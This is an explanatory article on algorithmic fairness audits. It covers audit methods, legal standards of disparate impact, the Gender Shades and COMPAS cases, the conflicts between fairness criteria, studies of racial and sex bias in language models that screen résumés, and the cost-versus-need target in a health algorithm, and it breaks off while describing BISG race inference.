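# Algorithmic auditing for bias and fairness: what it checks and why it misses long-run effects

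## What a fairness audit is and how one is carried out

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use software to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or treatment. A fairness audit assesses such a system against a stated criterion of fairness, so that someone has to answer for the result. The criterion usually compares protected groups, which are people who share a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Responsibility often falls on both the provider, which builds or serves the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. For example, a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain hires with it.

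Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observe in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define the term more narrowly in *AI auditing*. Their definition requires an assessor separate from the engineers who built the system, a named target, stated expectations to judge the target against, and the aim of accountability. The assessor may work for the same company but must be on a separate team. A study of a model that researchers trained themselves to illustrate a point does not qualify, because the model was never deployed and no one is accountable for it.

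A benchmark test is narrower than an audit. It scores a model on a fixed set of questions or images, and an auditor may use the score as evidence, but the score alone doesn't hold anyone accountable. An impact assessment is usually written before deployment. Its writers forecast whom the system might affect, and they may not yet have any decisions to measure. Continuous monitoring means recalculating chosen figures for as long as the system runs. Most audits are instead point-in-time audits, which examine one sample from one version of the system, at one date or over one fixed period. Groves (2024) argues in *Code & conduct* that auditors should test routinely, if not continuously, because a risk can enter at any stage from data collection to the way staff use the tool.

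### From paired tests to software

The method comes from civil-rights research. Vecchione and colleagues recount that US civic groups and researchers worked together in the 1940s and 1950s to gather evidence of racial discrimination. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups relied on this evidence to persuade people. By the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development was paying for large in-person tests, which showed widespread discrimination against Black people looking for a home.

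In a paired test, two applicants match in everything the researcher can control except one trait, such as race. If a landlord offers a flat to one and turns the other away, race is the likely reason. But the testers may also differ in manner or bearing in ways nobody records, so many researchers switched to written applications. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with invented résumés, four to each employer, and varied the signals of race. Résumés that signalled a Black applicant got far fewer callbacks. Such studies deceive employers, but courts have held them legal, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023).

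Invented applicants can't attend interviews, so a paper test covers only the first stage of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 such studies, of which only 13 followed the process to a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback.

Software auditors borrowed some of this. They write programs, known as sock puppets, that pose as users and vary one trait at a time, or they recruit volunteers. The Markup, a news organisation, had a panel install a custom browser that recorded data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. But most audits of high-stakes software don't use experiments. A hiring or credit model often takes no input for race or sex, so the auditor can't vary those traits directly. Instead, auditors usually run data on people from each group through the system, leaving in all the differences between the groups, and compare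 the results.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

That change of method also changes the legal question. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that never mentions the trait disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not anyone meant it to. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court described both as violations of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on job discrimination. If an applicant shows disparate impact, the employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an available alternative with less disparate impact.

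Auditors use paired tests to look for disparate treatment and compare selection rates to look for disparate impact, but the methods do not correspond exactly to the legal theories. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes the comparison of selection rates as a statistical method with no legal theory of its own, and notes that data can also help prove intent. Equal selection rates do not rule out unequal treatment. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises the same group on another. The two biases cancel out in the totals, but each member of the group is still judged by different rules from everyone else.

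In 2026 the US federal government moved to abandon disparate impact. On 22 April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes the theory from its regulation on equal credit. The rule took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, that the commission's reading of the statute's disparate-impact provisions was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said that the commission's guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. In July the National Law Review reported that the commission planned to rescind parts of those guidelines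 and that final action was projected for November.

None of this repeals Title VII. Liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines, according to the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), and the theory also survives in numerous state laws, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed suit over the credit rule on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. An American auditor who compares groups is therefore still measuring something a company can be sued for, though this is now in dispute for federal credit law.

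### The steps of an audit

Suppose an employer wants an audit of a tool that ranks job applicants. The auditor first has to identify the system and its version, including its settings. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's face-recognition product and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored the 99 per cent confidence threshold Amazon recommended for public-safety uses, and the ACLU replied that it had used the default, 80 per cent. Vecchione and colleagues want auditors to test the conditions people really use. This seems right, because a recommended setting has no effect if the police leave the default on.

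Next the auditor chooses which groups to compare, including whether to combine traits and look at Black women as well as at women and at Black people. The auditor then chooses a criterion, which might be equal selection rates or equal error rates, and then the data, which might be the employer's past decisions, a test set built for the purpose, or invented applicants. Each choice can change the result, and none of them can be settled by arithmetic.

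The calculation is often the shortest step. In the standard practice, which Ferrara describes and criticises, the auditor picks one metric, computes it over a test set and compares the result with a fixed threshold. A common threshold in the United States is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, so the tool fails.

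The report should let a reader check all of these choices, but often it doesn't. For example, the firm O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing examined HireVue's hiring software and reported finding no bias. Vecchione and colleagues point out that its report gave no details of the dataset behind that finding, so a reader cannot tell whether the finding would hold for any other pool of applicants.

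After the audit, the provider may repair or withdraw the system, the deployer may stop using it, and either may dispute or ignore the result. Groves notes that developers do not necessarily act on an auditor's findings. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, campaigners and consultants. They found that concrete consequences, such as a redesign, a recall or a ban, were fairly uncommon.

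### Who audits, and what they can see

A developer's own audit team has the most access, including to the model, its training data and its documentation. The team can rerun the model on altered applications and measure how much each feature changes the score. But it works for the company that an unfavorable finding would hurt. Twitter had already audited its image-cropping software for bias internally when users began posting test pictures in which the previews repeatedly kept the white faces and cut the others.

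A hired auditor works with what the client provides. In hiring or credit, Ferrara writes, this is typically the applicants' data, their protected traits and the ranking, but not the scoring function that produced it. The auditor can see from these records how real applicants fared, but needs to run the model to find out how it would have treated a slightly different applicant. Even records can be hard to get, and auditors routinely told Groves that access to data was their greatest obstacle.

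Regulators can go further where a statute lets them demand information a company would rather withhold. Groves lists the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and its Information Commissioner's Office among the bodies with power to audit algorithms. The Australian competition regulator and the Netherlands Court of Audit also have this power but have used it sparingly. Complaints from the public sometimes prompt an investigation. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's card was 20 times his wife's, although the couple shared their assets. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing.

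Outside researchers and journalists can usually only submit inputs to a system and record its outputs. They need no contract and can publish what they like. But they rarely know who the system's real applicants are, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may retaliate against these auditors or attack their methods. One way around the lack of records is for people in Europe to request their own data under the General Data Protection Regulation and donate it to researchers, who pool the files and look for patterns.

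### Gender Shades and the repeat audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) needed only query access for *Gender Shades*, one of the best-known audits. They tested three commercial services, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. None of the three companies gave accuracy figures on standard test sets in its documentation.

In the two existing test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the subjects, so a service could do badly on darker faces and still score well. They built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for a high share of women in parliament and a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale,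 and the researchers merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through all three services and calculated the share of each group that each service mislabelled.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

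Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 per cent, which might have seemed adequate. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the portraits but at least 61 per cent of each service's errors.

The European parliaments might have published better photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where picture quality was consistent and skin types varied. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Only 91 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned, so the zero error rates deserve some caution, but the pattern held for all three services. The portraits were also posed and front-facing, and error rates on everyday pictures would probably have been higher. A larger limit is that the audit tested only a component that labels faces, which is not yet a decision about anyone. It did not test the products that other companies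 could build with that component.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to about 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM, but it was still the highest of any group at each company. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies not named in the first audit. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the service from Kairos, a smaller firm, mislabelled 22.5 per cent. These rates were close to those of the named companies a year earlier.

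This is decent evidence, but not proof, that publicly naming the companies led them to improve. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. A company could also have rebuilt the test set from the published description and tuned its service to it. IBM did replicate the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent, but IBM counted only the answers its service gave with more than 99 per cent confidence. All these figures are now out of date because they describe versions from 2017 and 2018, and the 2017 figures were outdated within months.

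### Treatment now and effects over years

Two audits fifteen months apart showed that the software had changed, but neither followed any individuals over time. They therefore couldn't show whether a woman whom a service mislabelled in 2017 lost anything as a result, then or later. Audits normally have this limitation. Vecchione and colleagues note that they typically look at one episode, such as one job search or one credit application, while discrimination also builds up over a lifetime.

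An auditor can check how a system's decisions treat different groups now by comparing those decisions for one version of the system and one set of applicants. The system's long-run effect is the difference between what happens to those groups over years with the system in use and what would have happened without it. Measuring this effect takes years of follow-up and an estimate of the outcomes without the system, which nobody observed. The two findings can also conflict. A lender may approve two groups at the same rate today, but one group may be worse off in five years if many of its borrowers could not repay and nobody will lend to them again.

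## The fairness criteria an audit calculates

To compare how a system treats different groups, an auditor has to choose a fairness criterion, a rule that some rate must be the same, or nearly the same, for every group. Several criteria are in common use, each based on a reasonable idea of fairness, but a system can often satisfy one only by failing another.

The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical lender that receives applications from 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 600 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 400 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, but this example assumes we know.

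| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives, TP) | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives, FN) | 120 | 80 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives, FP) | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives, TN) | 320 | 480 |

Most group criteria use rates that follow from these four counts, where n is the size of the group:

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
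|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / n | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | 56% | 44% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 85.7% | 72.7% |

### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, or P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). Here Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the applicant, G is the applicant's group, and the bar means "among people with". The idea is that a person's group should not affect whether they get a loan.

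Auditors rarely require exact equality. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio, which New York City's law on automated hiring tools uses. The lender's ratio is 0.44 / 0.56 = 0.786, which falls below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. Eight more approvals in group B would bring it to exactly 0.8.

These figures are easy to calculate because they don't require knowing who repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that this is also their main weakness. A lender could choose carefully in group A, approve people at random in group B, and still pass if it approved the same percentage of each group. This can happen without bad intent if the lender has little data on group B. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve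 600 people in A and 400 in B, for an impact ratio of 0.667, which is worse than the imperfect model's.

The second objection is strong only if repayment is a fair measure. If people in group B repay less often because employers underpay them, an auditor might still want equal selection rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

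The impact ratio also doesn't measure who applies. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders give the example of an employer that hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. Its impact ratio is a perfect 1, although it hired 50 men and one woman.

Conditional demographic parity is a less strict version that compares only people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as income. The auditor then has to decide which differences between the groups are legitimate, but a difference in income may itself result from the same discrimination the audit is meant to detect.

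### Equal error rates

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B), where Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. The moral case is that people who would repay a loan deserve the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so people who would not repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups. The lender satisfies both criteria.

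A perfect model always passes these tests, which is one reason Hardt and colleagues prefer them to demographic parity. They also argue that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the lender. If a model works badly for group B, the lender has to find better data on B or accept equally poor predictions for everyone, instead of turning away more of B's good borrowers.

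A lender whose model fails equal opportunity can usually fix it by setting a different score cut-off for each group. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender may also have to decide some cases at random. But a lender that uses different cut-offs for Black and white applicants could face a legal claim of disparate treatment.

### Equal meaning of a decision or score

Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value, the share of approved borrowers who would repay, to be the same in both groups: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B). The lender fails this criterion, since 85.7 per cent of approved borrowers in A would repay but only 72.7 per cent of those in B.

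Calibration applies the same idea to scores. Among people with any given score s, the same share should repay in each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version in which the score must also equal the share who repay, so 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group. They argue that if a score of 0.7 meant a lower chance of repayment in group B than in group A, a loan officer who noticed would have a reason to treat B's applicants worse than A's with the same score.

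A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once the lender sets a cut-off. If most approved borrowers in one group score just above the cut-off and most in the other score far above it, approved borrowers in the two groups will repay at different rates.

### Why the criteria conflict

The lender's error rates are the same for both groups, but its approvals are less reliable in group B. A short derivation shows that the lender could not have avoided this, however careful it was.

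In a group of n people, np would repay, and the lender approves np × TPR of them. Another n(1 − p) would not repay, and the lender approves n(1 − p) × FPR of those. So for every good approval there are (1 − p)FPR / (p × TPR) bad ones. By the definition of PPV, that ratio is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova used to explain the conflict:

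FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.2. If p differs between the groups and PPV is the same, FPR and TPR can't both be the same, except in trivial or nearly trivial cases, such as a lender that never approves anyone who would fail to repay.

Suppose the lender wants B's approvals to be as reliable as A's while still approving 80 per cent of B's good borrowers. The identity gives a false positive rate for B of 0.667 × 0.167 × 0.8, or 8.9 per cent, so the lender would have to approve only 53 of B's 600 bad risks instead of 120. Because A's false positive rate would stay at 20 per cent, this would break equalized odds. It would also lower B's selection rate to 37.3 per cent and the impact ratio to 0.667, so an auditor using the four-fifths rule would conclude that the lender had become less fair.

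Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for a similar reason. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the lender, that is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the difference between selection rates of 56 and 44 per cent. The selection rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, so it is useless for distinguishing them.

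Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no scoring method can satisfy three fairness criteria at once unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The criteria are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who would repay, and the same average score in both groups for people who would not.

Suppose people who would repay have the same average score, x, in groups A and B, and people who would not repay also have the same average score, z, in both groups. If p is a group's base rate, its average score is px + (1 − p)z. Calibration makes that average equal to the base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)z, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)z. If x is below 1, this equation has only one solution for p, so both groups must have the same base rate. If x equals 1, then z must be 0, and the score perfectly separates people who would repay from people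 who would not.

The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a human loan officer's estimates as well as a computer's. Accepting approximate fairness helps only to a degree, because even nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But the proof assumes fixed base rates, and people's responses to a system can change those rates and alter the conflict.

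Chouldechova found that allowing even a small difference in PPV makes a fairly large range of error rates possible. So although the theorem shows that a system can't meet all the criteria at once, it doesn't justify every gap a company might blame on it.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known in 2016 through an argument over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later arrest records. The county used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

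COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts anything above 4 as higher risk. A "positive" here is a higher-risk label, which is bad for the defendant. A false positive is a defendant who got that label but had no new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
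| Higher-risk label, among those not arrested again (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those arrested again (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those with a higher-risk label (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe (later renamed equivant), which sold COMPAS, rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that the score satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis showed that the scores were well calibrated.

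Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova pointed out that with base rates of 51 and 39 per cent and similar predictive values, at least one error rate had to differ between the groups. But the identity also shows how much of the difference the base rates force. If PPV and TPR had been the same for both races, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, but it was 1.9 times. The rest comes mainly from the score flagging a larger share of the Black defendants who were later arrested. Longer criminal records don't account for the whole gap either. Among people who were not arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

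Which criterion matters more depends on what the label leads to. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk label means a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average racial gap in punishment is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months, Black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If a high score led to counselling instead, the same gap in false positive rates would be much less troubling. For decisions about who stays in jail, ProPublica's criterion seems to me more important, because it counts the people who are jailed needlessly. But a judge still needs a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant, and no reform of COMPAS could have fully satisfied both demands.

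*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data, so the figures, particularly the base rates, may be off. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since the police never identify many offenders.

### Criteria for individuals

All the criteria so far compare averages, which can look fair even when a system treats individuals arbitrarily. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed instead that a system should treat any two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose at hand.

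The exact definition assumes a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants, from 0 to 1, and uses M(x) for the chances of each outcome for applicant x. Fairness requires that M(x) and M(y) never differ by more than d(x, y). If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points.

Someone has to define the distance between two people, and *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of what makes two people similar. Any answer will contain most of the moral disagreement that the formula was supposed to settle. For example, people could disagree about whether two applicants with the same income are similar if one of them supports three relatives. Galdon Clavell and colleagues find individual criteria useful for examining particular cases but hard to scale up to an audit of a whole system.

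Counterfactual criteria compare each person with a hypothetical version of the same person who has a different protected trait. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as a form of individual fairness in which the hypothetical version is the similar individual. It is hard to decide what else about the person would have changed. A woman who had been born a man might have studied a different subject and earned more, and the answer depends on a theory of how sex affects education and pay. Few auditors have such a theory that they could defend if a client challenged it.

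### Matched profiles for language models

Auditors can avoid that problem by changing much less. A language model that screens résumés usually reads the applicant's name, so an auditor can bring back the paired test, putting a typically white name on one copy of a profile and a typically Black name on the other. The auditor can also run tens of thousands of invented applicants through the model, when an employer might notice that many.

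In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, identical in education, work history, age and sex. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer, to keep random variation out of the comparison.

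The racial gap comes only from pairs in which the two applicants get different answers. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named applicant does. The gap is (b − c) / N, where N is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, b was 953 and c was 443 out of 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. If names made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and a split this lopsided would almost never occur by chance. A large field experiment with human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

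Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training methods caused the reversal. That is plausible, but their study can't confirm it, and it compares the newer models with only one older model.

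Another study from the same year found the opposite pattern for sex. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary for each version, first as a regular recruiter and then as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for the male versions.

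The two studies measured different outcomes, and a model may well favour women for interviews and men for pay. They also varied different things. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns, but also described the women in warmer words and the men in more forceful ones. To separate these effects, they swapped the descriptions between the sexes in 300 of the résumés and tested them on four of the models. The forceful wording raised the salary estimate in every case. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the recruiter role but in only one in the expert role. Part of the reported salary gap is therefore a response to the wording of the descriptions, which matters if an auditor wants to report the gap as discrimination by sex.

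The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the candidate's name. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that showed almost no bias in a simple setting. When they added a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. An audit that leaves out the employer's actual instructions may therefore not test the system the employer uses.

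Group averages can also hide what happens to a particular applicant. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of résumés that differed only in the name. The average length and tone were almost the same for every group. But the sentence judging how well a candidate suited the job sometimes changed with the name, without consistently helping or hurting any group, and these changes carried over into simulated hiring decisions.

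A matched test comes close to the counterfactual criterion, but it measures only the response to the cues the auditor changed. A lender's model could give both applicants in every matched pair the same answer and still have an impact ratio of 0.786, because the real applicants in A and B differ in much more than their names.

### What the formulas depend on

Every group criterion in this section depends on the same two things. One is the model, f, including its cut-off, which turns an applicant's features X into a decision f(X). The other is the population at date t, D_t, which specifies how features, group membership and repayment occur together among the people who apply at that time. With these two in hand, an auditor can calculate every rate for a group g:

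- Selection rate: P(f(X) = 1 | G = g)
- True positive rate: P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)
- False positive rate: P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)
- Positive predictive value: P(Y = 1 | f(X) = 1, G = g)

All of these probabilities refer to D_t. Calibration has the same form, with the score in place of the decision. The result of any such audit is therefore a function of f and D_t, and the auditor has to recalculate it if either changes.

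Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this kind "oblivious" because they depend only on the decisions or scores, the outcomes and the groups, not on how the model reached its result. They constructed two cases to show this limitation. In one, the best score relies on a stand-in for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it relies on income, which differs by race but directly determines who can repay. Both cases produce exactly the same numbers, so no oblivious criterion can distinguish them, even though most people would judge them differently.

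The formulas also have no term for what happens after the decision. Repayment comes after the decision, but the formulas treat Y as a fixed fact about whether the applicant would repay, not as something that changes the applicant's life. The calculation counts the 120 people in group B who get a loan they can't repay only as false positives, so an auditor doesn't learn how the loan affected them.

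A second lender could have the same model and the same applicants. The original lender might charge heavy fees for missed payments and report every default to the credit bureaus, while the second writes off the debt and tells nobody. After five years, many of those 120 people would be much worse off with the original lender. On the day of the audit, however, both lenders would have an impact ratio of 0.786, equal error rates and the same gap in predictive value.

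## How data and scope limit an audit's result

The calculations for the hypothetical lender assumed that the auditor knew who would repay and which group each applicant belonged to. A real lender learns whether people repay only if it approves their loans, and it may have no record of anyone's race. An auditor with better records can still misjudge a system by measuring the wrong outcome, or by checking the software and ignoring the people who use it.

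### When the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need the help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had the software's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict.

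The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically marked patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the next year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The researchers also compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so the researchers also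 looked at blood tests and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Both results hold because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of these patients had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to get transport or time off work, and some Black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

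Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a programme without this gap. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those automatically marked for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model put at or above the 97th percentile.

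| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but those selected accounted for less of the spending. The programme was partly meant to save money, so the manufacturer's choice to predict cost was defensible, and other companies and public agencies had made the same choice. Selecting patients by predicted illness also assumes that the sickest benefit most from extra help.

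Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

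An auditor who had tested the original scores against the manufacturer's own target would have passed them. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that a conventional validity check would also have passed cost as a measure. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) therefore want auditors to establish who chose the target, what the alternatives were and why the recorded outcome represents the real goal. They expect the objection that auditors shouldn't make policy, and reply that choosing a target is already a policy decision. This seems right, although they overstate how much a better target would help. They say a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent, but that figure comes from the simulated swaps, and the model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained to predict illness reached only 26.7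 per cent.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

US law requires lenders to ask mortgage applicants their race but generally bars them from asking other applicants. Companies that can ask may get few answers. The networking site LinkedIn has race or ethnicity for only about 6 per cent of its US members, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). Those members volunteered the information, so they may not resemble the rest. Missing data on race and sex also affect the audits that New York City requires.

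Auditors often fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a surname and an address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of that race who live in area g. The denominator adds up this product across all races so that the probabilities sum to 1.

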